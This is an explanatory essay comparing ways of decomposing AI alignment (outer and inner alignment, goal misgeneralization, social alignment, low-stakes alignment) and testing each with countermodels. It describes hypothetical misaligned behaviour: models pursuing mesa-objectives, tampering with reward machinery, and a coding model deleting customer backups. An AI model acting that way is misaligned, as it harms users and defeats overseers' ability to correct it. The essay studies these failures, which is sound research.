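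Christiano preferred the narrow definition because the excluded problems seemed less urgent and likely to need different methods. Under this definition, an aligned assistant should also decide when to clarify what its user wants. For example, it should consider how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be before asking whether the user prefers apples or oranges. Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise, partly because nobody knew exactly what it means for an AI system to try to do something.

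A year later, in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano placed this problem in a tree whose root is "making AI go well". Shah, then writing a newsletter on alignment research, described its top level as alignment, competence, and coping with the impacts of AI. The tree is structured like a goal refinement, but Christiano used it to show how intent alignment fits in with other work on making AI go well. It is better read as an overview of that work than as a claim that success on the three branches would guarantee a good outcome.

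### One failure under three labels

Shah uses "inner alignment" more broadly than Hubinger. For Shah, inner alignment fails when circumstances change and the agent behaves catastrophically, as though it were pursuing an objective other than the one people want. This definition concerns only behavior, so it applies whether or not the agent contains an optimizer. Shah's version of the split has two subgoals. The agent should behave well on the training distribution, which makes it useful, and never behave catastrophically on the deployment distribution, which makes it safe.

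Shah wanted any requirement about all possible situations to be part of inner alignment, because outer alignment would then be a property of behavior that developers can check. If neither part includes such a requirement, a system can satisfy both and still behave badly outside training. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for walking on lava, but the training environment contains no lava. If outer alignment covers only the training distribution, this reward function is outer aligned. If inner alignment means behaving well according to the reward function, an agent that walks into lava whenever it can is inner aligned.

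John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, defines outer alignment differently in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), where it covers the training environment as well as the objective. Outer alignment then holds only if every system that performs well in training would also perform well in deployment, so a failure caused by a changed environment is always an outer alignment failure.

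The argument starts with a policy π that behaves badly by human standards. Let π* be the policy with the highest expected reward over the training distribution. If π = π*, a bad policy gets the highest expected reward in training, so outer alignment has failed. If π ≠ π*, the training procedure has failed to find π*. So if outer alignment holds, an inner alignment failure can come only from imperfect optimization.

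Wentworth illustrates this with evolution, treated as a training process that selects organisms for reproducing. In the environment where humans evolved, wanting birth control did not lead anyone to have fewer children because birth control was not available, but now it does. Wentworth calls this an outer failure because success at reproducing in the old environment is a poor guide to success in the new one. Masturbation was always possible, and evolution could in principle have removed it but did not optimize far enough, so Wentworth counts it as an inner failure.

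Hubinger's definitions classify birth control as an inner alignment failure, since people pursue goals that differ from reproductive fitness. This assumes that people are mesa-optimizers, which Hubinger thinks they probably are, though not typical ones. Birth control is also an inner failure in Shah's sense, because behavior that served one objective in the old environment serves another in the new one.

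Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth's labels would make nearly every problem an outer one, because developers can never make training identical to deployment, and in most plausible AI threats the system gains access to capabilities it lacked in training. Ngo proposed instead that bad behavior is an outer problem if the training reward function, or a natural extension of it, would have rewarded the behavior highly. It is an inner problem if a mesa-optimizer deliberately chose it to further its own goals. If neither applies, it is a robustness problem.

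In reply, Wentworth agreed that people could separate generalization from outer alignment and restated the main claim as

outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization ⇒ alignment.

This goal tree has three subgoals, and inner alignment is not one of them. Wentworth argues that mesa-optimizers cause problems of their own only by exploiting weaknesses in the training procedure. A biological parallel is a gene variant that persists by biasing inheritance in its own favor, even though it makes the organism somewhat less fit.

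Another participant in the debate worked out a maze example that makes the differences easier to see. Developers train an agent to find the exit of a maze. Every training maze has a green cell directly left of the exit, and some have green cells elsewhere. The agent learns to go to a green cell, step right, and try another green cell if it is still inside. In a new maze with no green cell by the exit, it searches forever.

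The original example assumes the agent is a mesa-optimizer. If it follows a fixed rule instead, with no internal search, the same failure gets a different label under each of the three schemes. The table includes this case, which the original does not discuss, and labels it using the published definitions.

| Maze case | Hubinger | Shah | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new maze has a green cell by the exit | No failure | No failure | No failure |
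| Some new mazes lack it; the agent is a mesa-optimizer | Inner alignment | Inner alignment | Outer alignment |
| Some new mazes lack it; the agent follows a fixed rule | Objective robustness | Inner alignment | Outer alignment |
| Training and new mazes both include some without it, but training stopped early; the agent is a mesa-optimizer | Inner alignment | Unclear, since nothing shifted | Inner alignment |

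Wentworth's later formula would class the outer failures in the table as generalization errors. The agent behaves the same way in the second and third rows, so developers would have to look inside the model to choose between Hubinger's labels. A team responsible for outer alignment would have to deal with the missing green cells under Wentworth's original definition, but could leave them to someone else under Hubinger's.

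Teachers still use the term "inner alignment", but not always in Hubinger's strict sense. An MIT course page, *Week 3: Inner Alignment*, defines it as the question of whether the goals a model pursues match its training objective. The page lists both mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization (the kind of failure seen in the CoinRun agent) as ways inner alignment can fail.

### Splits that bring in society

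All these schemes refer to what "people" or "the operator" want. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out that Hubinger's definition of impact alignment does not specify whose judgment counts. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system's goals are consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, in which its goals are consistent with society's and take account of everyone the system affects.

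Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into three steps. The operator identifies goals that would lead to the desired actions, then conveys those goals to the system, which translates them into actions. They claim that if all three steps work perfectly, no direct alignment problem remains. The steps are therefore claimed to be sufficient, so they form a goal tree. However, Korinek and Balwit describe perfect success as an idealized benchmark and doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the steps in practice.

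Korinek and Balwit give an example of each step going wrong. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network and is dismayed when it increases political polarization. The goal he identified was too narrow. Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother Jonathan, and it calls his boss. The phone got the wrong goal from his words. Ted leaves race out of the data for a program that screens job applicants, but the program learns to use names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of implementation.

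Social alignment replaces the operator's goals with society's at the first step. In another version of the story, Mark learns about the polarization and carries on regardless. The system now does what its operator wants, so direct alignment holds, but social alignment fails because the system harms other people. If society had complete preferences about everything the system might do, and ran the system itself, social alignment would reduce to direct alignment. Since people often disagree, Korinek and Balwit require only that a socially aligned system's choices fit the rankings on which society generally agrees. This leaves some conflicts unresolved.

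### Lists of properties and lists of risks

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, survey the field using four principles with the acronym RICE:

- Robustness: the system operates reliably in diverse situations and withstands unforeseen disruptions.
- Interpretability: people can understand its decisions and intentions, and its reasoning is truthful and not concealed.
- Controllability: people can direct its behavior and intervene when necessary.
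- Ethicality: it adheres to global moral standards and respects the values of human society.

Robustness here includes keeping both the right objective and the ability to pursue it, so it overlaps with several of Hubinger's subgoals. Ji and colleagues describe the RICE principles as characteristics that an aligned system should have and as "intermediate objectives in service of alignment", but they do not claim that a system with all four must be aligned.

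The same survey also divides the work of alignment into a repeating cycle. Forward alignment trains a system, using feedback and methods for coping with distribution shift. Backward alignment evaluates the system, governs its use and revises the requirements for the next round. Ji and colleagues roughly match learning from feedback to outer alignment and learning under distribution shift to inner alignment. Their other two areas, assurance and governance, have no counterpart in the outer/inner split. The cycle is a list of activities, and carrying them out doesn't guarantee an aligned system. For example, a developer could evaluate a model thoroughly and find that it is misaligned.

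Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from harm and identifies four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Google DeepMind's summary (2025) calls mistakes "accidents". The technical plan covers only misuse and misalignment. DeepMind's researchers expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to greatly reduce mistakes. They leave structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions that a single developer can't create.

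The four areas are a list of failures. Someone could turn the list into a goal tree by making each item a subgoal, such as "no severe harm comes from misuse", and claiming that every severe harm falls into at least one area. This refinement would follow the case pattern from requirements engineering. It would also need subgoals for mistakes and structural risks, and the technical plan does not supply those subgoals.

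The decompositions also draw their boundaries in different places. When a model helps a criminal exactly as asked, DeepMind classifies the case as misuse. Ji and colleagues might not count the model as misaligned, because it does what its user intends. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it has direct alignment but lacks social alignment. On Hubinger's definition, it is not impact aligned if "people" includes the victims.

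DeepMind plans two lines of defense against misalignment. Better oversight and training are meant to make the model aligned, while monitoring and access controls are meant to limit the harm if it is misaligned anyway. The split into inner and outer alignment has no equivalent of the second line, because it covers the objective and the model but not the safeguards around the model.

AISI's three problems are also a list of problems to solve. The debate-based safety case sketch is closer to a goal tree, but even a complete argument for its narrow conclusion would leave the general alignment problem unsolved.

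## Do outer alignment, inner alignment and robust capability add up to safe behavior?

Hubinger's tree is the easiest of these decompositions to test, because its arrows are explicit implications and its terms are defined. Each of the three arrows has a countermodel. An extra assumption about the world would rule out each countermodel, but some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others.

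### Does a model's behavior reveal its goal?

Inner alignment and objective robustness differ only in that the first refers to the mesa-objective and the second to the behavioral objective. The arrow from inner alignment to objective robustness therefore holds whenever the two objectives match, and Hubinger argues that they should match in a mesa-optimizer.

Inner alignment and objective robustness don't match in the following invented case. A warehouse robot plans its routes by internal search. Its mesa-objective is to put each parcel in the bay numbered on the label, which is exactly what its reward measured in training. The bays in the training warehouse were numbered from left to right. In a new warehouse they are numbered from right to left, but the robot still counts from the left, so it skillfully delivers parcels to the mirror-image bays. Its mesa-objective hasn't changed, so it is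 still inner aligned. But an observer who judges only by its behavior will infer that its goal is to put parcels in the mirror-image bays. A perfect policy for that goal would misplace nearly every parcel, so the robot isn't objective robust.

The missing condition, which Demski identified, is that the agent must be capable enough for its behavioral objective to match its mesa-objective, even under distribution shift. People often fall short of this. As one participant in the debate pointed out, a person may aim to be happy and still do many things that don't make them happy. Demski's condition concerns capability, which appears in Hubinger's tree only at the last step, so the inner alignment branch depends on something in another branch.

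The best reply is that a perfect observer would allow for mistakes. Hubinger defines the behavioral objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, and a good enough method might infer that the robot is trying to match the labels and has miscounted. Whether it would depends on what "perfect" means, and the two possible readings give opposite diagnoses of the robot. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, called this part of the definitions "thorny territory" because of that ambiguity.

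| What the observer assumes | Behavioral objective | Objective robustness | Capability robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot makes no mistakes | Parcels in the mirror-image bays | Fails | Holds |
| The robot may make mistakes | Parcels in the labeled bays | Holds | Fails |

If the observer assumes no mistakes, capability robustness is almost guaranteed, because any agent does well at whatever its own behavior maximizes. Safety then depends almost entirely on objective robustness. Hubinger explains that the definitions refer to optimal policies to describe what an agent would do if it made no mistakes. This fits the second reading better, and on that reading the robot is no longer a countermodel.

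However, the second reading requires the observer to tell mistakes from aims. If an agent always acts optimally and an experimenter can watch it in every possible environment, its choices determine its reward function up to a change of scale and zero point, at least when the possible states and actions are finite. The aims of an agent that can make mistakes are harder to infer. A robot that wants the labeled bays but counts from the wrong end makes the same deliveries as one that wants the mirror-image bays and counts correctly. The experimenter could tell them apart by showing the robot which way the numbers run, since only a robot that wants the labeled bays would then change its route. With a large language model, it may be much less obvious what information would separate the two explanations.

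The arrow also covers only models that have a mesa-objective. Demski considered counting systems without one as inner aligned, but decided that this would admit "a lot of dumb things". That definition would also make the implication false, because the maze agent that follows a fixed rule about green cells has no mesa-objective and would count as inner aligned, but it isn't objective robust. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that developers might avoid the inner alignment problem by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising. The arrow wouldn't apply to the resulting models, so developers would need another way to make them objective robust.

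Demski's proposal in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* avoids the difficulty by defining intent alignment in terms of the mesa-objective, so nobody has to infer a goal from behavior. Under this definition, the robot is intent aligned but lacks inner robustness, because it doesn't pursue its mesa-objective effectively in the new warehouse. Under Hubinger's original definitions, the implication holds for mesa-optimizers whose behavior reveals their goal. That assumption is plausible for a very capable system but doubtful for a system in unfamiliar conditions.

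### A policy that the reward accepts and people don't

The next arrow, from outer alignment and objective robustness to intent alignment, has a more serious gap, because the AI in the countermodel is neither confused nor incompetent.

Objective robustness requires a policy to be impact aligned with the base objective. People can judge an action to be bad, but a base objective only assigns scores, so someone has to decide which scores count as bad. On a weak reading, any policy that scores above some threshold qualifies, but outer alignment concerns only models that get the highest possible score.

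Suppose a company trains a model to write software. The reward is 10 points for code that passes every test, minus one point if the model deletes the customers' backups, a penalty the programmers set far too low. The model has three possible policies. A policy is acceptable under the base objective if it scores above 5.

| Policy | What the model does | Score | Accepted by the base objective | People's judgment |
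|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes working code and leaves the backups alone | 10 | Yes | Good |
| B | Writes working code and deletes the backups | 9 | Yes | Catastrophic |
| C | Does nothing | 0 | No | Useless but harmless |

B is the optimal policy for the model's behavioral objective, perhaps because the model learned to value free disk space. The base objective is outer aligned, because A alone has the highest score and people approve of A. The model is objective robust in the weak sense, because B scores 9, which is acceptable under the base objective. Both premises therefore hold, but the model is not intent aligned, because people find B catastrophic.

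This reward is outer aligned under Hubinger's definition, which covers only models that perform optimally. In ordinary language, it is fair to call the reward a bad one and say it shouldn't count as outer aligned, but that requires a stronger definition, under which people must approve of everything the base objective accepts. Adding that condition as a domain property makes the refinement complete. In the example, the company could make the property true by raising the threshold to 9.5, or by increasing the penalty for deleting backups to 6 points, which would lower B's score to 4.

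Another repair is to read objective robustness more strongly, as requiring that the optimal policy for the model's behavioral objective also be optimal on the base objective. B fails this requirement because it scores 9 when 10 is possible. Outer alignment and strong objective robustness then imply intent alignment, given one further assumption. Let π be the optimal policy for the model's behavioral objective. By strong objective robustness, π gets the highest possible score on the base objective. By outer alignment, any model that gets this score is intent aligned, so people have no objection to the optimal policy for that model's own goal. If we assume that a model that follows π has a goal for which π is the optimal policy, then people have no objection to π, so the original model is intent aligned.

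The last sentence of the proof also requires a perfect inverse reinforcement learning method to exclude objectives that give every policy the same score. Such an objective is consistent with any behavior, and it makes the catastrophic policies optimal too. Hubinger's definition doesn't specify how a perfect method should break ties between objectives that fit the behavior equally well.

The strong reading closes the gap by requiring exactness, so a goal whose best policy scored 9.99 would fail even if that policy were harmless. Demski raised a related worry about judging a goal's alignment only by its best policy. Training is unlikely to find that policy, so a goal is not aligned enough if policies that score almost as well are severely misaligned.

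A compromise is to allow a margin, ε. People must approve of every policy that scores within ε of the maximum, and the model's goal must favor one of those policies. Together, these conditions entail intent alignment, by the same argument as before. In the software example, any margin smaller than one point works. A wider margin makes the inner problem easier, because the model's goal doesn't have to match the reward so closely, but it makes the outer problem harder, because the reward has to be accurate for more policies.

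Separate teams would have to agree on the margin. Suppose the team designing the reward shows that every policy within half a point of the maximum is safe, and the team training the model shows that the model's goal favors a policy within two points of the maximum. Both teams have met their own targets, but the model could still favor policy B, which is within two points of the maximum but outside the half-point range shown to be safe.

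Experiments with ordinary classifiers show that what is true of a perfectly trained model may not be true of the model that training produces. In *Misaligned by Design*, economists trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They compared the obvious method, building this ratio into the loss function, with training on a standard loss and then adjusting the finished model's predictions for the ratio. The second method did better in every run and at every stage of training, even by the measure that counted missed cases 99 times as heavily. The researchers found the same pattern in an image-recognition task.

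Their explanation is that a loss function influences both which answer a model gives when it is uncertain and how much it gains by becoming less uncertain. The 99-to-1 loss pushes every prediction toward pneumonia, which is right for a cautious doctor, but it also reduces how much the model gains by learning to tell doubtful cases from clear ones. A model that learned perfectly would do as well as possible under either method, so the harm comes entirely from imperfect learning. As far as anyone knows, these classifiers had no mesa-objectives, and none of their errors resembled policy B. The experiments are still evidence against assuming that a reward that produces the right behavior when fully optimized will also give good results when optimized imperfectly.

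Some apparent counterexamples don't satisfy the premises. A model whose goal matches its reward perfectly might endanger people by taking over the machinery that issues the reward and giving itself the maximum score forever. But if tampering earns the highest score, a model that performs optimally may tamper, so the reward isn't outer aligned by Hubinger's definition and the case doesn't refute the implication.

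### Is alignment transitive?

Demski's version of the step treats alignment as transitive, so a model whose goal is aligned with a good reward must also be aligned with people. Whether this is true depends on what "aligned" means, which Demski deliberately left open.

Alignment between objectives is transitive if "aligned" means that every policy that is best by the first objective is also best by the second. If every policy that is best by the model's objective is best by the reward, and every policy that is best by the reward is best for people, then every policy that is best by the model's objective is best for people. But alignment isn't transitive if "aligned" means only that the best policy by the first objective is acceptable by the second. In the software example, B is best by the model's objective and acceptable by the reward, and A is best by the reward and acceptable to people,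 but B isn't acceptable to people.

Alignment might also be a matter of degree. In a simple model, the mesa-objective M, the base objective R and people's preferences P each give a score to many policies, and the correlation between two sets of scores measures how well they agree. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises.

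*Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) points out that correlation is not transitive in general, so X can be positively correlated with Y, and Y with Z, without X being positively correlated with Z. Good Morning America gives an example from the batting records of the New York Yankees. Players who hit more triples (hits that take the batter to third base) tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to hit more home runs, but players who hit more triples tended to hit fewer home runs. Triples and home runs both count as base hits, but triples depend mostly on speed and home runs mostly on power.

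*When is correlation transitive* derives exactly how much two correlations guarantee. Applied to alignment, the argument begins by rescaling each set of scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This doesn't change any correlation, and it means that the correlation between two sets of scores is simply the average of their product. Let a be the correlation between M and R, and b the correlation between R and P. Each outer set of scores then splits into a part that follows the reward and a part that has nothing to do with it:

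M = aR + √(1 − a²) H

P = bR + √(1 − b²) K.

Here H is what the model values apart from the reward, and K is what people value apart from the reward. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and neither is correlated with R. Multiplying the two lines and taking the average removes every term that contains R only once, which leaves

corr(M, P) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × corr(H, K).

Since corr(H, K) must lie between −1 and 1, the result is

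ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ corr(M, P) ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If both links have the same strength a, the lower limit simplifies to a² − (1 − a²), or 2a² − 1. Two links of 0.8 therefore guarantee an end-to-end correlation of only 2 × 0.64 − 1 = 0.28. Two links of 0.7 give 2 × 0.49 − 1 = −0.02, so they don't guarantee a positive correlation.

| Strength of each link | Guaranteed from end to end | If H and K are uncorrelated |
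|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The lower limit is reachable, because H can be the exact opposite of K. The last column gives the average result if the three sets of scores are otherwise random, which *When is correlation transitive* also proves. Alignment may well do worse than this average, because H and K are opposed whenever what the model values beyond its reward comes at the expense of what people value but the reward left out. For example, a reward might ignore users' privacy, and a model trained on it might come to value collecting data.

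The guarantee also weakens with each added link. We can picture a correlation as the cosine of an angle between two directions, and in the worst case the angles add up. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so the ends of a two-link chain can be 74 degrees apart, which gives the 0.28 in the table. With three links of 0.8, the ends can be 111 degrees apart, a correlation of −0.35. Safer and Watson also asked how strong the links must be to guarantee a chosen overall correlation. By the formula above, two equal links must each have a correlation of about 0.95 to guarantee 0.8 overall.

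A model can pass a correlation test and still choose a bad policy, because correlation averages over all policies, whereas a capable model chooses the ones it ranks highest. Suppose there are 1,001 policies. The model and people agree on 1,000 of them, giving 500 a score of 1 and the other 500 a score of 0. The model gives the last policy a score of 2, and people give it −1. The correlation between the two sets of scores is still about 0.98, even though the policy the model scores highest is the one people score lowest.

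Outer alignment and objective robustness therefore entail intent alignment if the policy specified by the model's goal is exactly optimal on the reward, or if both parts use the same margin. It isn't enough to say only that the model's goal is close to the reward and the reward is close to what people want.

### Good aims, good performance and rare disasters

The last arrow leads from intent alignment and capability robustness to impact alignment. Hubinger concludes that a system with both properties will always take aligned actions. But an agent can perform well without performing perfectly, and an agent that takes even one catastrophic action is not impact aligned.

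Suppose that each action has a chance p of being disastrous, independently of the others, and that the system takes n actions. The chance that none of them is disastrous is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If p is one in a million and n is a million, this is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. With 100,000 actions the chance is about 10%, and with 10 million it is more than 99.99%. To keep the chance below 1% over a million actions, p would have to be about one in 100 million.

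A system that causes a disaster once in every million actions could easily count as performing well. If an ordinary action scores 1 point and a disaster scores 0, its average score is 0.999999. If a disaster instead scores minus one million, the average falls to about zero, which would not count as good performance. But intent alignment doesn't determine how large the penalty is. It only requires the optimal policy to be acceptable, and the optimal policy avoids disasters whether the penalty is one point or a million.

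The assumption that failures are independent matters too. A million copies of a model may all make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose the million actions come in 1,000 batches of 1,000 identical decisions, and each batch has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. The chance of any disaster is about 0.1%, but a batch that goes wrong causes 1,000 disasters. The average number of disasters is still one, the same as if the failures were independent.

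These numbers of actions are realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers usually test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing a one-in-a-million failure. This holds even if the tests perfectly sample real use, so the problem is separate from distribution shift. OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how common certain behaviors are, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), the simulation loses resolution for sufficiently rare behaviors.

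Autonomous agents make the problem worse. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the examples of an agent that deletes a production database or makes an irreversible financial transaction. Because a language model's output is partly random, the same agent with the same instructions might do this in one run and not in a billion others.

Yang and colleagues developed a way to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the event. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces the rare output more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. For some events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. They tested it on two small models, using events whose true probabilities they could check. It estimates the risk for one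 input at a time. It could help a developer check whether a particular kind of disaster is rare enough, but the developer has to know which disaster to look for.

### The well-meaning AI researcher

Kosoy's review contains a countermodel that doesn't depend on chance. A well-meaning AI researcher, trying to build something useful, unknowingly builds a powerful AI system that is not aligned with people. The researcher's goal is fine, since someone who pursued it without mistakes would never build such a system. The researcher is also good at the job and copes well with new situations, but still acts catastrophically. Kosoy says it is not clear to her in what sense this researcher lacks capability robustness.

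The obvious answer is that the researcher isn't capability robust, because accidentally building a dangerous AI is a very bad way to pursue a good goal. The implication then holds, but only if "performs well" means that the agent never makes a catastrophic mistake, however unusual the circumstances. Under that definition, capability robustness nearly restates the top goal. It is also much harder to achieve than it sounds, since a human expert with an excellent record would lack it.

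Kosoy doubts that any agent could meet such a standard without limits on the situations it may face. The no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory show, roughly, that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible world. An agent that does well in some unfamiliar worlds must therefore do badly in others. Kosoy guesses that Hubinger has in mind an agent that keeps learning after deployment, or one that notices when it can't handle a situation and fails gracefully. Either property would be useful, but the definition of capability robustness includes neither, and the researcher in the example doesn't notice that anything is wrong until it is too late.

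Someone could instead deny that the researcher is intent aligned. If an observer assumes that the researcher makes no mistakes, as in the first row of the robot table, the researcher seems to want a dangerous AI. The premise is then false, so the case is no longer a counterexample to the arrow. But under this assumption, every serious accident would count as evidence of bad intentions. The assumption also goes against Hubinger's reason for mentioning optimal policies, which was to set mistakes aside.

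Another defense weakens the top goal. Perhaps the researcher took every reasonable precaution, and people who knew only what the researcher knew would not have judged the work bad. If impact alignment means making decisions that were reasonable at the time, the researcher is impact aligned. In requirements engineering terms, this gives up some adequacy to get completeness, because the catastrophe can still happen when the weaker goal is met.

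The most persuasive defense is that systems with good aims and good general ability hardly ever cause a catastrophe by accident, which would supply the missing domain property. According to Demski, Hubinger thinks the most important cases of catastrophic behavior are intentional, meaning that they come from a misaligned objective. Shah has argued similarly that a system that tries to do what people want could still make mistakes but is much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Others add that as models improve, mistakes from incompetence should become rarer, while a model with a bad goal becomes more dangerous.

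This property may hold, but that is an empirical claim and needs its own evidence. For example, Christiano's aligned assistant could make the same mistake as Kosoy's researcher. One critic of Christiano's narrow definition worried that well-meaning AI systems could give people power or new options faster than their moral judgment can adapt, or generate arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Greater capability might make both problems worse, since a more capable system can change people's circumstances faster and argue more convincingly. Even if each action becomes less likely to cause an accident, the number of actions may grow enough that total accidents still increase.

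### When no single decision matters much

Rare disasters would be less of a problem if no single decision could do much harm. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behavior matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

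Christiano also gives a more formal version. The system makes T decisions. The number ρ is the most that a single decision can change the expected value of the outcome, assuming that the system is aligned from then on. The number k is the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can use new data to retrain the system. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that was aligned all along, to be no more than about

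ρk√T.

Suppose the loss from a single decision is at most one unit, retraining takes 100 decisions, and the system makes a million decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the total loss is at most 1 × 100 × √1,000,000 = 100,000 units, or 0.1 units per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the average loss is at most 0.01 units per decision. This limit on the average keeps shrinking because the limit on the total loss grows only with the square root of the number of decisions.

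Now suppose that everything at stake over the first million decisions is worth a million units, and that one bad decision could destroy all of it. Then ρ is a million, and the limit on the total loss is 100 billion units, far more than there is to lose. The formula still holds, but it is useful only when ρk, the damage that the system can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

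Christiano argues that under this condition a good training objective is nearly all that developers need. The total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions, each measured as though an aligned system made all the later ones. If the objective measures these losses accurately, continued training works directly to reduce their sum. For convex loss functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no misleading dips, mathematicians have proved that training achieves a limit of this kind. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, based on informal arguments and experience.

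The low-stakes condition deals with several of the countermodels. A one-in-a-million error is tolerable if it does little harm, although the top goal then has to change from "no bad actions" to "little harm in total". The warehouse robot would misplace parcels for a while and then learn the new numbering. The software model would also be much less worrying if the company kept a second copy of the backups out of its reach. Deleting the first copy would then take an hour to fix by restoring files, and one point might be a fair penalty.

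Kosoy's researcher remains a countermodel, because building a powerful unaligned AI is the kind of single step that the condition excludes. Christiano states that the condition requires that no AI system in the world be able to corrupt its training process quickly or seize resources from people. Many scenarios that worry alignment researchers involve a system doing one of these things. Christiano also warns that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, because it may deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which looks serious enough to correct.

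## Does treating alignment as a problem of generalization close the gaps?

Demski's generalization-focused approach is about how a model behaves and leaves open what goal it has. If the model behaves well on the training distribution and is robust, meaning that it also performs well on the base objective elsewhere, it should behave well everywhere. With the warehouse robot that counts bays from the wrong end, we don't have to decide whether its goal is the labeled bays or the mirror-image ones. The parcels end up in the wrong place either way, so the robot isn't robust.

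### What learning theory can promise

This approach can also draw on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how performance on a sample carries over to new cases. For example, if a finished model passes all of n independent tests drawn from some distribution, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that distribution is below about 3/n. Passing 3,000 tests would therefore put the rate below about one in 1,000. This bound holds regardless of how the model works internally.

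The result covers only the distribution the tests came from, but a short argument extends it. Suppose no situation is more than w times as common in use as in training, and the model fails at a rate ε in training. Each kind of failure is then at most w times as common in use, so the overall failure rate is at most wε. With w = 5 and ε = 0.1%, this bound is 0.5%. If a situation occurs in use but never in training, no finite w exists and the argument gives no guarantee.

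Demski's first version of the route also has a countermodel, the agent whose reward gives it points for walking on lava, which it never encounters in training. The agent behaves well in training and is robust by the standard of its reward, but it destroys itself when it encounters lava. Ruling this out requires a base objective that is also right about new situations, which brings back most of the demanding form of outer alignment that the route was meant to avoid.

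### A subgoal that training cannot realize

Demski also noticed that objective robustness requires the model to agree with the base objective outside training, but in ordinary machine learning only the scores on training data can shape the model.

The video game CoinRun, in which the player tries to reach a coin, is an example. One reward function could give 10 points for touching the coin, and another could give 10 points for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so both functions give the same scores. Two training runs that start from the same random numbers, one with each reward, will produce the same agent. If the coin is then moved to the middle, no agent can both take the coin and reach the end, because touching the coin ends the level. The agent must fail one of the two reward functions, and nothing in training could have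 determined which.

In requirements engineering terms, Demski's graph gives the training process a subgoal that it cannot realize. The process monitors scores on training inputs and controls the model's parameters, but the subgoal depends on scores the process never receives. The agent might happen to prefer coins, which would satisfy the subgoal, but training cannot ensure that it does.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. If the goals require very different behavior elsewhere, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The theorem doesn't show that this will happen, because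 real training methods favor some agents over others. To rule it out, developers need either data that remove the ambiguity or a reason to expect training to favor agents with the right goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' 2022 CoinRun experiments are the classic case of competence generalizing while the apparent goal does not. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layout and obstacles varied, so the agents learned robust skills, but the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it.

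The researchers then looked for the agent's goal. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. In 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest near the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. The objective-focused route requires deciding which of these was the agent's goal, whereas the generalization-focused route requires only knowing that the agent missed the coin.

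Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward fitted "go to lines" and "go to yellow things" equally well, so whether the choice was a mistake depends on what the researchers wanted.

### More data, and better-chosen data

The obvious remedy is to train on situations where the possible goals conflict. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. The bound wε explains part of the benefit. A level with a randomly placed coin is at most 50 times as common in testing as in training (w), so an agent that fails 0.1% of the time in training (ε) will fail at most 5% of the time in testing. But the bound is useful only when the training failure rate is very low, because an agent that ignored coins completely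 could still succeed in 98% of the training levels.

Agents sometimes do better than any such bound can guarantee. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent learned to find coins anywhere, even though it had never seen one in the other 80%.

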